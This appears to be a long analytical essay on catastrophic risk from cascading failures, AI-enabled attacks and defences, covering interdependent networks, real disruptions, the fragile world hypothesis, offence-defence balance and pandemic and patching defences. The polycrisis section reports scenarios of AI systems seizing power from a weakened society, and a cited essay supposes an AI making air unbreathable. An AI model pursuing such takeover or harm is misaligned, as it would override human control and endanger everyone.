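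Systems that depend on each other can fail more abruptly than a single system. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models two networks, such as power stations and the computers that control them. Each power station needs one particular computer, and that computer needs the same power station. Parts that lose their connection to the main body of their own network also stop working. When a power station fails, its computer fails too, which cuts off other computers and shuts down the power stations that need them.

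A single network whose parts have an average of four links to one another falls apart only after about 75 per cent of its parts have failed at random. If two such networks depend on each other, they collapse after 39 per cent have failed, and the share of parts still working drops suddenly from about 31 per cent to almost none. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review of the field, identifies this abruptness as the main difference from single networks, which weaken gradually.

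Losing 39 per cent of all power stations at random is a large, widespread failure. A small shock is enough only in networks with few spare links. With 2.6 links per part instead of four, the loss needed falls to about 6 per cent. The model also leaves out batteries, backup generators and spare computers, and it assumes that every part depends on exactly one part of the other network. It is more useful as evidence that dependence between systems lowers the margin of safety than as a forecast of how much a real grid could lose before failing.

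A simpler calculation leads to the same conclusion. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) extends the cascade formula to several connected systems. Suppose each failure in an electricity or communications network causes, on average, 0.5 more failures in the same network and 0.4 in the other. The combined m is 0.9, so a single failure leads to an average of ten in total, including the first. Engineers who studied either network alone would measure an m of 0.5 and expect two.

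### Six cases

The table lists six well-known disruptions, with one estimate of the loss from each.

| Event | Who or what started it | Estimated loss | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| North American blackout, 2003 | Accident | $4–10 billion in the United States | Up to 4 days |
| NotPetya, 2017 | A state (Russia) | About $10 billion | Days to months |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Criminals | $4.4 million ransom, plus fuel shortages | 5 days |
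| CrowdStrike update, 2024 | Accident | $5.4 billion for the largest US companies | About 10 days |
| Red Sea shipping, from 2023 | The Houthi movement in Yemen | $7 billion in Suez Canal fees in 2024 | About 2 years of attacks, with pauses |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | Criminals | £1.9 billion | 5 weeks before production restarted |

The cost estimates come from different sources, including the White House for NotPetya and the insurer Parametrix for the CrowdStrike failure. They cover different things, so they are better for judging the scale of each event than for ranking the events.

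According to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*, the 2003 blackout began when three high-voltage lines in Ohio failed after touching trees, and operators at the company FirstEnergy did nothing because an alarm in their control room was not working. The first line failed just after three in the afternoon, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). Another major line failed about an hour later, and less than five minutes after that the north-east had separated from the rest of the eastern grid. People could therefore have stopped the cascade in the first hour, but not in the final few minutes. About 50 million people lost power. The cascade ended partly because the grid had broken into electrical islands, and the disturbance could no longer travel between them.

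The NotPetya attack, which the American and British governments attributed to Russian military intelligence, began with a corrupted update to a tax program widely used in Ukraine. The malicious software stole passwords and copied itself through each company's internal network, so a multinational with one office in Ukraine could lose computers on several continents. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 computers. NotPetya did not search the wider internet for new victims, so it could spread only within networks it had already entered and to others directly linked to them.

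WannaCry, a month earlier, did search the internet for new targets and reached about 150 countries. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million, which Bales cites to illustrate what cyberattacks can do. A security researcher halted it by registering a web address that the program checked before running. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea. Both programs used a hacking tool reportedly stolen from the US National Security Agency, so the two most famous computer worms of the past decade are evidence of what states can do.

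A criminal group called DarkSide got into Colonial Pipeline's office computers with a password for a remote-access account. The company then shut down its pipeline, which carries almost half the fuel used on the US East Coast. Drivers expected a shortage and filled their tanks, which emptied thousands of petrol stations. Much of the disruption spread through people's reactions rather than through the software, and it ended when the company restarted the pipeline. DarkSide said afterwards that it wanted money and had not meant to cause problems for society.

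In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some hospitals postponed operations. No computer infected another, so m between computers was zero, but the damage was still worldwide because all of them had received the same file. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but people had to repair many of the computers by hand.

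**The Red Sea.** From November 2023, the Houthis attacked more than 100 merchant ships. Most container lines rerouted their ships around southern Africa, which added about ten days to a voyage between Asia and Europe. Freight prices rose sharply, but the goods still arrived because the longer route could carry the extra traffic, so the disruption caused few further failures. The attacks paused after the ceasefire in Gaza in October 2025. The Houthis are only legally a non-state group, since they govern much of Yemen's population and have received missiles from Iran.

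Criminals broke into the systems of the British car maker Jaguar Land Rover at the end of August 2025, and the company stopped production for about five weeks. Britain's Cyber Monitoring Centre estimated that the attack affected more than 5,000 organizations, many of them suppliers left without a customer for their parts. The government guaranteed a loan of up to £1.5 billion to help the company and its suppliers through the stoppage.

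Small groups caused only two of the six cases, and both groups were after money. The cases are therefore weak evidence about what a small group could do if it wanted to cause as much damage as possible, especially now that AI agents can carry out some intrusions for people with no training. But none of the cases is a worldwide cascade caused by such a group. The failures that spread furthest came from a state and from a company's mistake.

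### The fragile world hypothesis

Bostrom describes how a single technology could destroy civilization. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, Manheim proposes that an accumulation of individually harmless technologies could have the same result. He suggests that if technological development continues indefinitely, systems will become so fragile that a shock large enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain. Each new technology depends on others, and eventually so many depend on one another that an ordinary failure can bring down the whole system, even if nobody has invented a weapon.

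The simplest version of the argument applies the arithmetic of Sotos's formula to parts instead of actors. If a system needs all of its 100 parts, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing in a year, the system has a 63 per cent chance of failing that year. Manheim compares an old family farm, which needed a blacksmith and draught animals and could borrow from its neighbours, with a modern one that needs satellites, computer chips and remote servers. Many modern farms rely on the same servers, so the farms could all fail together.

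Firms often do not know that their suppliers depend on the same source. After the 2011 tsunami, car makers discovered that their metallic paint suppliers all bought pigment from a single Japanese factory. Manheim also cites research on manufacturing, health care and consumer goods, which found that 12 to 13 per cent of firms' direct suppliers relied on the same suppliers further back in the supply chain.

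COVID-19 exposed a dependence of this sort on a much larger scale. Car makers cancelled orders for computer chips in early 2020 because they expected to sell few cars, and chipmakers gave the capacity to manufacturers of laptops and other electronics. When demand for cars recovered, the chips were not available, and a car that lacks a chip worth a few dollars cannot leave the factory. The industry built several million fewer cars in 2021 than it had planned. The virus caused the shortage indirectly, through the combined effect of thousands of firms each making a reasonable decision about their own orders, and the shortage lasted about two years.

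Manheim argues that firms will keep spending too little on protection. A company can lose no more than it owns, even if its failure would cost others far more, so it has no financial reason to protect the wider system. He also argues that moderate spending on safety could make matters worse. If failures become rarer but remain possible, people will build more on top of the system before it next fails, and the failure will be larger.

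Manheim lists several assumptions that the hypothesis depends on. New technology must keep favouring efficiency over resilience in at least one critical system, such as food or transport. Society must never become so rich that resilience is easily affordable. Some weaknesses must remain hard to find. For one system's failure to become a general collapse, people must also have lost the ability to return to simpler methods, and systems must either cause one another to fail or share a single point of failure.

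Manheim's examples show that hidden dependence is common, but not that it is increasing or that it leads to collapse. The paint shortage, for example, meant that some buyers could not get a car in certain shades of black or red. He also concedes that computer networks are not fragile in this way because engineers designed them to survive failures, but he argues that the engineers prepared only for failures they expected. This is a fair warning, but it falls far short of showing that collapse becomes almost certain.

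Manheim points out that better policing and a narrower range of motives would not reduce this risk, since the fatal shock could be an accident. That is true for accidents, but fragility also matters for Bostrom's argument because it reduces the force an attacker needs. If disabling one server could stop harvests across a continent, everyone able to disable a server could cause a catastrophe, even if no one's skills had improved.

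### Bales's polycrisis model

A cascade usually spreads one kind of failure from part to part, while in a polycrisis different kinds of crisis make one another worse. *Fragile world hypothesis/polycrises*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents the two ideas as closely related and quotes a definition in which crises in several global systems become "causally entangled".

Bales's model consists of three claims. The first is that AI will cause several distinct harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, easier access to weapons and greater inequality. The second is that these harms will interact, doing much more damage than the sum of their separate effects. The third is that the combined damage will be large enough to cause or constitute a catastrophe.

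The argument depends mostly on the second claim. Bales's main reason for it is that some harms weaken a society's ability to respond to others. Suppose a government has 100 units of emergency capacity, and a cyberattack and an epidemic each require 60. It can handle either one alone, but if both happen together, 20 units of need go unmet. Bales gives the example of COVID-19 in Britain, which at its worst left hospitals with little capacity for anything else. Repeated disasters can also exhaust people's willingness to cope. Disinformation may stop people from agreeing on what the problem is, and rich people who can buy protection may see little need to act.

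In this model, small groups are one of several sources of strain. Bales mentions that AI could help them carry out disruptive attacks, and that preventing and responding to those attacks could use up resources needed elsewhere. Even an attack far below the devastation threshold could add to the strain this way. The model therefore describes something close to what Kallenborn and Ackerman call systemic harm, in which terrorists leave a society less able to survive a later disaster.

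Bales defines catastrophe more strictly than Bostrom, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He describes three ways interacting crises might cause this: power could become extremely concentrated, people could gradually hand control of society to AI systems, or AI systems could seize power from a society too weakened to resist. He acknowledges that all three are speculative.

He writes that he has shown only that a catastrophic polycrisis is plausible enough to deserve more study, not that it is inevitable or even more likely than not. He deliberately concentrates on how things could go wrong and sets aside how AI might improve defences, but he acknowledges that interactions can also reduce harm, because an early disaster might lead to rules that prevent later ones. The model explains how moderate crises could add up to a catastrophe, but it doesn't provide a probability.

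### Why none of this has come close

An obvious objection is that people have repaired every modern cascade within hours, weeks or at most a few years, and that none came near Bostrom's threshold. World output is more than $100 trillion a year, so halving it for a decade would cost over $500 trillion. NotPetya's $10 billion in damage was about 50,000 times smaller.

If events that caused ten times the losses were ten times rarer, and a $10 billion event happened every five years, devastation would come about once in 250,000 years. That estimate depends on a pattern that is only an assumption. In Watts's model, a network near its upper limit produces many tiny cascades and then an enormous one, with nothing in between, so the sizes of past failures would not help predict the size of the largest one.

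The world's economies have been closely connected by digital networks for only about 30 years, so the absence of a devastating cascade is strong evidence only against a yearly chance of about 10 per cent or more. Confidence that the true chance is far lower has to come from knowing how these systems fail and how people repair them.

The formula for cascades leaves out repairs and changes in behaviour, both of which can limit the damage. In most of the six cases the equipment was intact, so engineers could restart power stations and reinstall software, and factories could reopen. If people repair parts faster than new ones fail, the cascade shrinks. People also adapt during a long crisis by rationing, finding substitutes and doing by hand what machines used to do.

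But repair has depended on help from places that were still working. If a cascade stopped power, transport and communications on every continent at once, no working region would be left to send engineers or spare parts. Destroying equipment would also cause a much longer outage than switching it off, since a large power transformer can take a year or more to replace. The objection is therefore strong against the claim that ordinary cascades will grow into devastation, but weaker against a cascade that spread everywhere before repairs began and did lasting physical damage. Nobody has shown that a small group could cause such a cascade.

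### Connection, numbers and modules

The number of capable actors affects how often a cascade starts, but how far it spreads depends on how systems are connected. If a thousand saboteurs could each ruin one of 100,000 isolated villages, 99 per cent would be left untouched. If all the villages relied on one grid, a single saboteur might be able to harm every one of them.

The average yearly damage is roughly the number of initial failures multiplied by 1/(1 − m), where m is the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes and is below 1. Doubling the number of equally dangerous actors doubles the damage. Raising m from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the damage by ten, even if the number of actors stays the same. Connections are "tight" when each failure puts heavy pressure on other parts that have little spare capacity or time to absorb it. A system can have many links without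 being tightly connected. A firm with five suppliers for the same component has more links than a firm with one, but depends less on each of them.

Dividing a system into modules that can work separately limits the damage from a failure, even if each module is very fragile, as long as failures rarely spread between modules. Suppose a world has 100 regions, and any failure inside a region ruins all of it. If each ruined region ruins 0.2 others on average, one initial failure ruins an average of 1.25 regions in total. If each ruins 0.9 others, the average total is close to ten. If each ruins more than one other, the initial failure can ruin most of the world.

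A link between systems that people or machines can cut quickly and restore later is more useful than permanent isolation, as the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 illustrates. The grid there collapsed within seconds, but automatic equipment cut the lines to France, and almost all of the rest of Europe kept its power. Engineers then reconnected the lines and used electricity from France and Morocco to restart the Spanish grid, and supply was almost back to normal by the next morning. Permanent isolation would also have stopped the failure from spreading, but it would have left Spain without this help.

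Modules offer little protection when they share a weakness. The computers that failed in the CrowdStrike case belonged to thousands of separate organizations, but disconnecting them from one another would have made no difference because each had already received the faulty file. Manheim contrasts engineered systems, where the backup is often an identical copy, with ecosystems, where different species can do the same job. An identical copy protects against random breakdowns but shares every design flaw. Containing such a flaw requires modules that use different software, or at least install updates at different times. Independent states may lack both safeguards if they all buy from the same supplier.

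Boundaries also fail if attackers strike many modules at once, or if a module cannot survive long without outside supplies, and they must be in place before an attack. After NotPetya, Maersk rebuilt its network from the only surviving copy of a vital set of records, which was on a computer in its Ghana office. That copy survived because the office had lost power before the attack, so the computer was offline when the malicious software reached the others.

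## Whether defence can keep pace with attack

The spread of dangerous abilities need not make the world less safe if defences improve just as quickly. Whether they can depends partly on the kind of attack, how much defenders spend, and how soon they start.

### Why there is no single balance

The offence-defence balance is the resources needed to cause a given harm compared with those needed to prevent or limit it. Scholars first used the term to describe how hard it was to capture another state's territory in a land war. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) applies it more widely, but each balance it describes holds only for a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors. A country might be well protected against tanks but poorly protected against computer viruses, so the claim that AI "favours offence" means little until someone specifies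 the kind of attack.

Even within one domain, people use "offence-defence balance" to mean different things, such as how much damage attacks do or how difficult they are. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) therefore recommends asking which way AI shifts the balance, rather than which side is ahead.

Some older definitions treat the offence-defence balance as a fixed ratio. If an attacker has to spend $3 million to overcome $1 million of defences, the balance is 3 to 1, and overcoming $2 million of defences should take $6 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that the ratio can change as both sides spend more. An attacker can go round a wall that covers half a border, so a wall along the whole border is much more than twice as useful. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940.

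### Ten hidden flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the same reasoning to "zero-days", software flaws that an attacker has found and the defender has not. Suppose a program contains N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender finds and fixes D of them at random. The share that the defender has missed is (N − D)/N, so the attacker can expect to have

A × (N − D)/N

usable flaws. The table gives the results for a program with ten flaws when both sides find the same number.

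| Flaws each side finds | Usable flaws the attacker expects | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 99.6% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% |

When the attacker and defender have each found only a few flaws, they have mostly found different ones, so if both search harder, the attacker gets more flaws to use. Once each has found more than half, searching harder helps the defender, because the defender has few flaws left to find.

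However, an attacker may need only one flaw, and the chance of having one that the defender has not fixed stays at 90 per cent or more until all ten are fixed. A small group that could find only one flaw would have a 10 per cent chance against a defender who had fixed nine. But if 20 such groups each tried independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 88 per cent. A defender who has fixed nearly every flaw is therefore well protected against a single weak attacker but not against many.

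AI tools that search for software flaws help both attackers and defenders find more. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the short-term effect could favour either side. Attackers may gain while the tools still find only a small share of the flaws, but if everyone uses similar tools, both sides will tend to find the same flaws, which helps defenders. In the long run, they expect defenders to win if defenders can find a large majority of the flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones.

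All of this assumes that defenders make the effort. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) warns that organizations with little money for security may not. Suppose a system has ten flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find one at random. The attacker can expect to have 0.9 usable flaws, because there is a one-in-ten chance that the defender has found and fixed the same one. If the attacker then finds all ten while the defender still finds only one, that number rises to nine.

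Some kinds of defence never reach the point where extra effort by both sides helps the defender. Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of hitting. On average, one missile in 25 gets through, so ten missiles produce 0.4 hits and 100 missiles produce four, even though the ship fires ten times as many interceptors at the larger attack. To do better, the defender would have to fill every possible path to the ship, which Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt is practical. They think swarms of defensive drones might do something similar, because drones can hover and coordinate.

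They leave attacks with pathogens to future work. Whether defenders could ever achieve complete coverage against these attacks depends on what they try to cover. Nobody could prepare a vaccine for every possible pathogen, but pathogens reach people by only a few routes, such as air, water, food and insect bites. Blocking one route protects against every pathogen that depends on it.

### Has the balance changed before?

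Some people think history suggests that defence can keep pace with attack. The share of the world's people killed in war each year has varied enormously since 1400 but shows no clear long-run trend, even though armies have gone from swords to bombers. Since the 1970s the price of computing has fallen by a factor of about ten million, yet nobody has taken over the world with cyberattacks. This may be because attackers also have to defend themselves. A state that invents a new weapon expects its rivals to copy it, so it has a strong reason to develop a defence as well.

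*Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* replies that deaths in war are a poor measure of the balance between attack and defence, because strong defences can make a war longer and deadlier, as they did in the First World War. A brief advantage may also be enough for an attacker to conquer or wipe out its target. States have often done this to their neighbours, and it made little difference to the victims whether the conqueror later lost its advantage.

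The essay's other main objection is that humans have biological weaknesses an attacker might not share. In its example, an AI system makes the air unbreathable, and people have to spend enormous sums on sealed shelters while the AI needs no protection because it does not breathe. Small groups of humans do share these weaknesses, so the argument applies less well to them. It still applies to attackers who have secretly vaccinated themselves, and to those in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual who do not mind dying. Neither has the usual reason to develop a defence that others could later use.

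Defenders also respond to new threats, which limits how far the balance can shift. *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance* gives the example of $10,000 of drones that could destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier. The navy would then buy any effective protection that cost less than the carrier, so the more an attack threatens to destroy, the more its victims can afford to spend on stopping it. This reasoning fits a navy that owns the carrier better than it fits a pandemic, where the losses fall on everyone and each person or company has little reason to pay for everyone else's protection. Defenders also need time to respond, and an effective countermeasure has to exist.

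Past experience gives little help in predicting particular shifts in the balance between attack and defence. War on the Rocks notes that such forecasts have often failed. Before 1914, European leaders underestimated how much machine guns and barbed wire would favour defenders.

### Recipes for ruin

The hardest case for defence would be what Michael Nielsen calls a "recipe for ruin", a simple, cheap way to cause immense destruction. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) says that a person or small group with typical education and resources could follow such a recipe. His examples include cheap antimatter bombs and easily made deadly pandemics. Nobody knows of such a recipe today, but he thinks people are likely to find one eventually if research continues under present institutions.

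Nielsen's main reason is that nature has often held dangers that seemed absurd until somebody understood them. Admiral William Leahy, chief of staff of the American armed forces at the end of the Second World War, said the atomic bomb would "never go off". He had taught physics and chemistry and knew explosives well, but his expertise did not extend to nuclear explosions. Nielsen also says that Ted Taylor, a leading designer of American nuclear weapons, knew of a bomb so simple that he refused to explain it, though it still needed plutonium.

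These examples are good evidence that experts can overlook a dangerous possibility, but weaker evidence that a cheap and easy one exists. The atomic bomb surprised Leahy, yet it took a vast industrial project to build. Nielsen admits he is relying largely on intuition, and suggests that people's training shapes their views, since physicists and chemists have repeatedly seen simple rules produce startling effects and economists have not.

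Other inventions, or existing immunity to a virus, could make some recipes much less dangerous. Nielsen calls a recipe "dominant" if it would be extremely hard to defend against no matter what else people had invented. An easy way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface would be dominant, though he considers it implausible. He thinks tiny machines that copy themselves out of control are a more serious possibility. The only protection against a dominant recipe would be to avoid the research that leads to it.

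Finding a recipe for ruin would be the most direct way to settle whether any exist, but it would also create the danger. Nielsen says scientists feel a strong temptation to look for one and should resist it. Even finding one would not prove Bostrom's hypothesis, because a recipe might exist without making catastrophe nearly inevitable. A failed search would prove very little, since there are far too many possible technologies to search.

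People can still test parts of the idea safely. They can measure whether the barriers to known weapons are getting weaker, for example by tracking the cost of equipment or giving novices harmless laboratory tasks. They can also measure how well defences work against harmless substitutes for the real threat. Such tests could show that a particular danger is manageable, or that a protection everyone relies on has stopped working, but they could not rule out a dominant recipe that nobody has thought of.

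### Known and unknown threats

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) recommends reducing the harm from AI capabilities that have already spread, as well as trying to control which systems people build. Defenders can reduce this harm before, during and after an attack. Some measures work only against identified threats, while others also work against unexpected ones.

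| Stage | Threat must be known | Also works on unknown threats |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Screening DNA orders, patching software | Safer programming languages |
| Detect | Tests for particular germs or malicious programs | Sequencing everything in sewage, monitoring for unusual network activity |
| Limit spread | Most vaccines | Clean air, respirators, divided networks |
| Recover | Drugs for a particular disease | Offline backups, reserves of food and equipment |

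Measures that target a known threat are often more effective, but an attacker who knows what they cover can choose something else.

### Defending against a pathogen

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives two reasons for thinking so: treatments take a long time to develop, and a pathogen multiplies in the meantime.

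**Screening DNA orders.** Many laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order. Companies that screen orders compare each one with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. In 2023 researchers including Kevin Esvelt tested screening by sending disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus to 38 companies, and 36 of them supplied the pieces. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software missed many of them. After an update, the software caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work. Screening can therefore improve quickly once somebody finds a weakness. But it relies on sequences resembling known dangers, and a customer refused by careful companies may still be able to buy from a careless one.

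**Early-warning sampling.** Laboratories can look for disease in sewage before patients reach a doctor. In 2022 this revealed poliovirus in London, and the health service offered children extra vaccine doses before any case of paralysis was known. Those laboratories were looking for polio. To find an unknown virus, they would have to sequence all the genetic material in a sample and look for anything unfamiliar that was becoming more common. This is more expensive, because most of the material is harmless and a new virus is rare at first. If infections double every five days, a system that detects outbreaks at one-tenth the size gives about 17 more days of warning.

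**Vaccines.** Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorized the first fully tested vaccine just under 11 months later. The vaccine prevented about 95 per cent of symptomatic cases in its main trial. The international vaccine coalition CEPI wants to shorten the process to 100 days.

Even developing a vaccine in 100 days could be too slow. Suppose 1,000 people are infected when work on the vaccine begins. If infections double every five days, about a billion people will be infected after 100 days. If precautions lengthen the doubling time to 20 days, the number will be 32,000. A fast vaccine programme therefore depends on other measures to slow the disease first. Manufacturers also still have to make billions of doses. Vaccines that work against a family of viruses would save time, but only against members of that family.

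**Clean air and protective equipment.** An N95 respirator must filter at least 95 per cent of particles in a standard test, whatever the particles are. It protects less well if it fits badly or people take it off. Suppose masks, as people actually wear them, halve both the amount of virus an infected wearer breathes out and the amount other wearers breathe in. If everyone wears one, an R of 3 falls to 3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and the epidemic shrinks. If only half the population wears one and people mix evenly, R falls only to about 1.7.

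Trials in everyday conditions have found smaller benefits. In Bangladeshi villages, a campaign raised proper mask-wearing from 13 to 42 per cent, and symptomatic COVID-19 fell by about 9 per cent. Most of those masks were not respirators, and most people still did not wear one properly, so the trial is weak evidence of what a well-equipped population could achieve in an emergency.

Ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light can remove or kill airborne germs without anyone having to wear protective equipment. In a room where the air mixes well, tripling the supply of clean air cuts the average concentration of virus by about two-thirds, but it does much less to protect two people talking face to face. A small trial in Australian care homes found no clear overall reduction in respiratory infections from filters in residents' bedrooms, perhaps partly because residents also spent time elsewhere.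 There is good evidence that these methods clean the air, but much less evidence on how far they would slow an epidemic if most buildings used them.

Respirators would also help society recover, even if there were too few for everyone. Workers who run power stations, water supplies and food deliveries could wear them and keep working, which would make a cascade of other failures less likely.

### Finding software flaws faster than people can fix them

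In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organizations early access to Mythos Preview so that they could find flaws in their own software before attackers had a comparable model. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that they had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by June, when Anthropic announced plans to add about 150 organizations. Anthropic also searched open-source software, which anyone can read and small teams of volunteers often maintain. *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the model flagged 23,019 possible flaws there, though many still needed checking.

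Repairs have been much slower than discovery. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026) describes a study by the security company Tuskira of 1,596 verified flaws that Anthropic reported over about nine weeks. Anthropic reported about 25 flaws a day, while maintainers visibly repaired about 1.5 a day. About 6 per cent had a known fix by the end of the period, although maintainers may have fixed others without announcing it.

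Garfinkel and Dafoe's model assumes that defenders fix every flaw they find. Suppose a system has ten flaws, and an attacker and a defender each independently find nine. The attacker can expect to have 0.9 usable flaws if the defender fixes everything it finds, but about 8.5 if the defender fixes only 6 per cent. Better tools for finding flaws may therefore do little for defenders unless they can also fix more of them.

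By November the backlog had grown. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings in Anthropic's records, of which only 217, or about 0.6 per cent, were marked as fixed. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes since September. The backlog is probably less dangerous than it looks, because not every finding is a real flaw. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, also traced 442 officially catalogued flaws to Anthropic, only two of which attackers were known to have exploited.

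In June the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic would not release details. Withholding the details of an unpatched flaw protects people who use the affected software, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to judge how useful the project has been.

AI can help with repairs too. In a 2025 competition run by DARPA, a US defence research agency, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted in real software and repaired 43 of them. But the software's maintainers and the organizations that install each repair still have to check that it does not break something else.

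### The delay before people install a fix

A patch can help attackers, because comparing the old and new versions of a program may reveal the flaw. They can then target anyone who has not installed the update. The WannaCry worm of 2017 exploited a flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. Attackers are now faster. IT Brew's *How CISOs can prepare for a new wave of AI-discovered software vulnerabilities* (2026) reports a finding by the security company Palo Alto Networks that some attackers start scanning for a flaw within 15 minutes of its announcement.

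Companies usually can't install a patch that quickly. Tuskira estimates that testing commonly takes two to six weeks, and that three to five months pass between a private report of a flaw and a working fix in a company's systems. Researchers who find a flaw normally wait before publishing the details, to give users time to update. Anthropic describes the convention as 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one arrives sooner. The wait protects people only if attackers don't find the flaw themselves or work it out from the patch.

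Installing patches faster has its own risks, as the faulty CrowdStrike update showed. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of flaws disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 in November, more than double the total for 2025. Microsoft fixed a record 622 in its July monthly update. In November, computer failures hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator, possibly because engineers were rushing to install patches. Companies can reduce this risk by updating a few machines first, but the rest then stay exposed for longer.

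Other defences don't require anyone to find the flaw. A company can keep backups offline, disconnect equipment too old to receive updates, and divide its network so that an intruder cannot reach all of it. Safer programming languages prevent whole classes of flaw, though rewriting old software takes years. Some intrusions will still succeed, but these measures can keep them from becoming disasters.

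### Using the months before a capability spreads

When an AI company develops a dangerous new capability, most attackers cannot use it straight away. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this delay an "adaptation buffer" and proposes using it to prepare defences, since society would already know roughly what attackers were about to gain.

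Toner proposes this because she doubts that governments can keep a given capability scarce for long. Training the most advanced model gets more expensive every year, but matching an older model's abilities gets much cheaper. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could begin by watching a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough soil. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* makes the related point that restricting access relies on a single barrier, while resilience spreads defences across society.

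Companies can lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of a model that others can copy. Better forecasts also help by letting defenders start earlier. For biology, Toner suggests screening access to key materials, stockpiling protective equipment, expanding disease monitoring and preparing to scale up vaccine production. For software, she suggests training the operators of vital services, building AI-based defences and planning how to recover from a large attack. She offers these as a sketch rather than expert recommendations, and warns that the buffer could be too short if AI advances very quickly.

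Open-weight models are several months behind the best closed ones, and repairing a single flaw could take up much of that time. Tuskira's figure of three to five months starts when somebody privately reports a flaw, so it doesn't include the time needed to find it. Companies that update automatically may finish in time, but a hospital with old equipment and few technicians probably will not.

Project Glasswing in effect tested early access, and the results suggest that early access alone is not enough. Seven months after the project began, Anthropic's records listed few repairs to open-source software. Those records do not show how many flaws the partners fixed in their own products, so the project may have achieved more than the records indicate.

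Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, compare the buffer to a COVID-19 lockdown, which gives a country time to prepare but cures nobody. China kept infections low for two years, but many of its elderly people remained unvaccinated, and a deadly wave followed when it lifted the restrictions. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to decide which organizations most need help, pay for tools those organizations can use, and send engineers to install them. One American programme is already spending more than $40 million on tools to find and repair flaws in hospital equipment.

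In biology, a few months is enough time to distribute stockpiled respirators or update screening software, but not to build vaccine factories or improve the ventilation in most schools and offices. Those projects have to start before anyone knows which capability is about to spread. Clean air and respirators are especially well suited to early preparation because they work against any airborne disease and would also reduce the harm from ordinary influenza in the meantime.

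## Policing, global governance and dispersed power as responses

Some weapons may have no good technical defence, and others may spread before the defences are ready. Bostrom considers four other ways to make a vulnerable world stable. Three would change a feature of the semi-anarchic default condition. The fourth would restrict technological development, which he otherwise assumes will continue.

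| Response | What it changes | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict technology | The premise that development continues | A general halt would be a disaster in itself, and a selective one mostly buys time |
| Change motives | The wide range of human motives | One remaining attacker may be enough |
| Preventive policing | States' limited ability to stop crimes beforehand | It doesn't stop states from attacking each other |
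| Global governance | The lack of a reliable way to settle high-stakes disputes | It doesn't by itself stop individuals |

### Slower technology and better motives

Bostrom defines "technology" broadly, so stopping it would mean ending nearly all invention everywhere. He thinks this is unrealistic, and that permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He is more hopeful about "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous inventions and speeding up protective ones. For example, he would discourage research on using lasers to enrich uranium, because it might let people make bomb material in smaller plants with less energy, and slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for that.

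Small changes in when technologies arrive can greatly affect the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a weapon will arrive in ten years and its antidote in twelve, and each year between them carries a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe. The total risk is then about 10 per cent. Delaying the weapon by one year and bringing the antidote forward by one would remove that risk. But if no antidote is possible, delay only postpones the danger, so Bostrom does not consider changing the timing a general solution.

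Scientists sometimes defend risky work by saying that somebody else would do it anyway. Bostrom replies that their work is a waste of time if it does not bring the discovery forward at all. If it does, he argues, not doing the work would delay the discovery, and even a month's delay could matter.

Changing people's motives also fails if even a few willing attackers remain. Greater altruism would do little to prevent harm caused by ordinary people either. Suppose everyone could save 1 per cent of their income by doing something that would devastate civilization if half the world did it. Bostrom finds it plausible that half the world would. If people became altruistic enough to resist until the saving reached 2 per cent, this would prevent devastation only when the saving was between 1 and 2 per cent.

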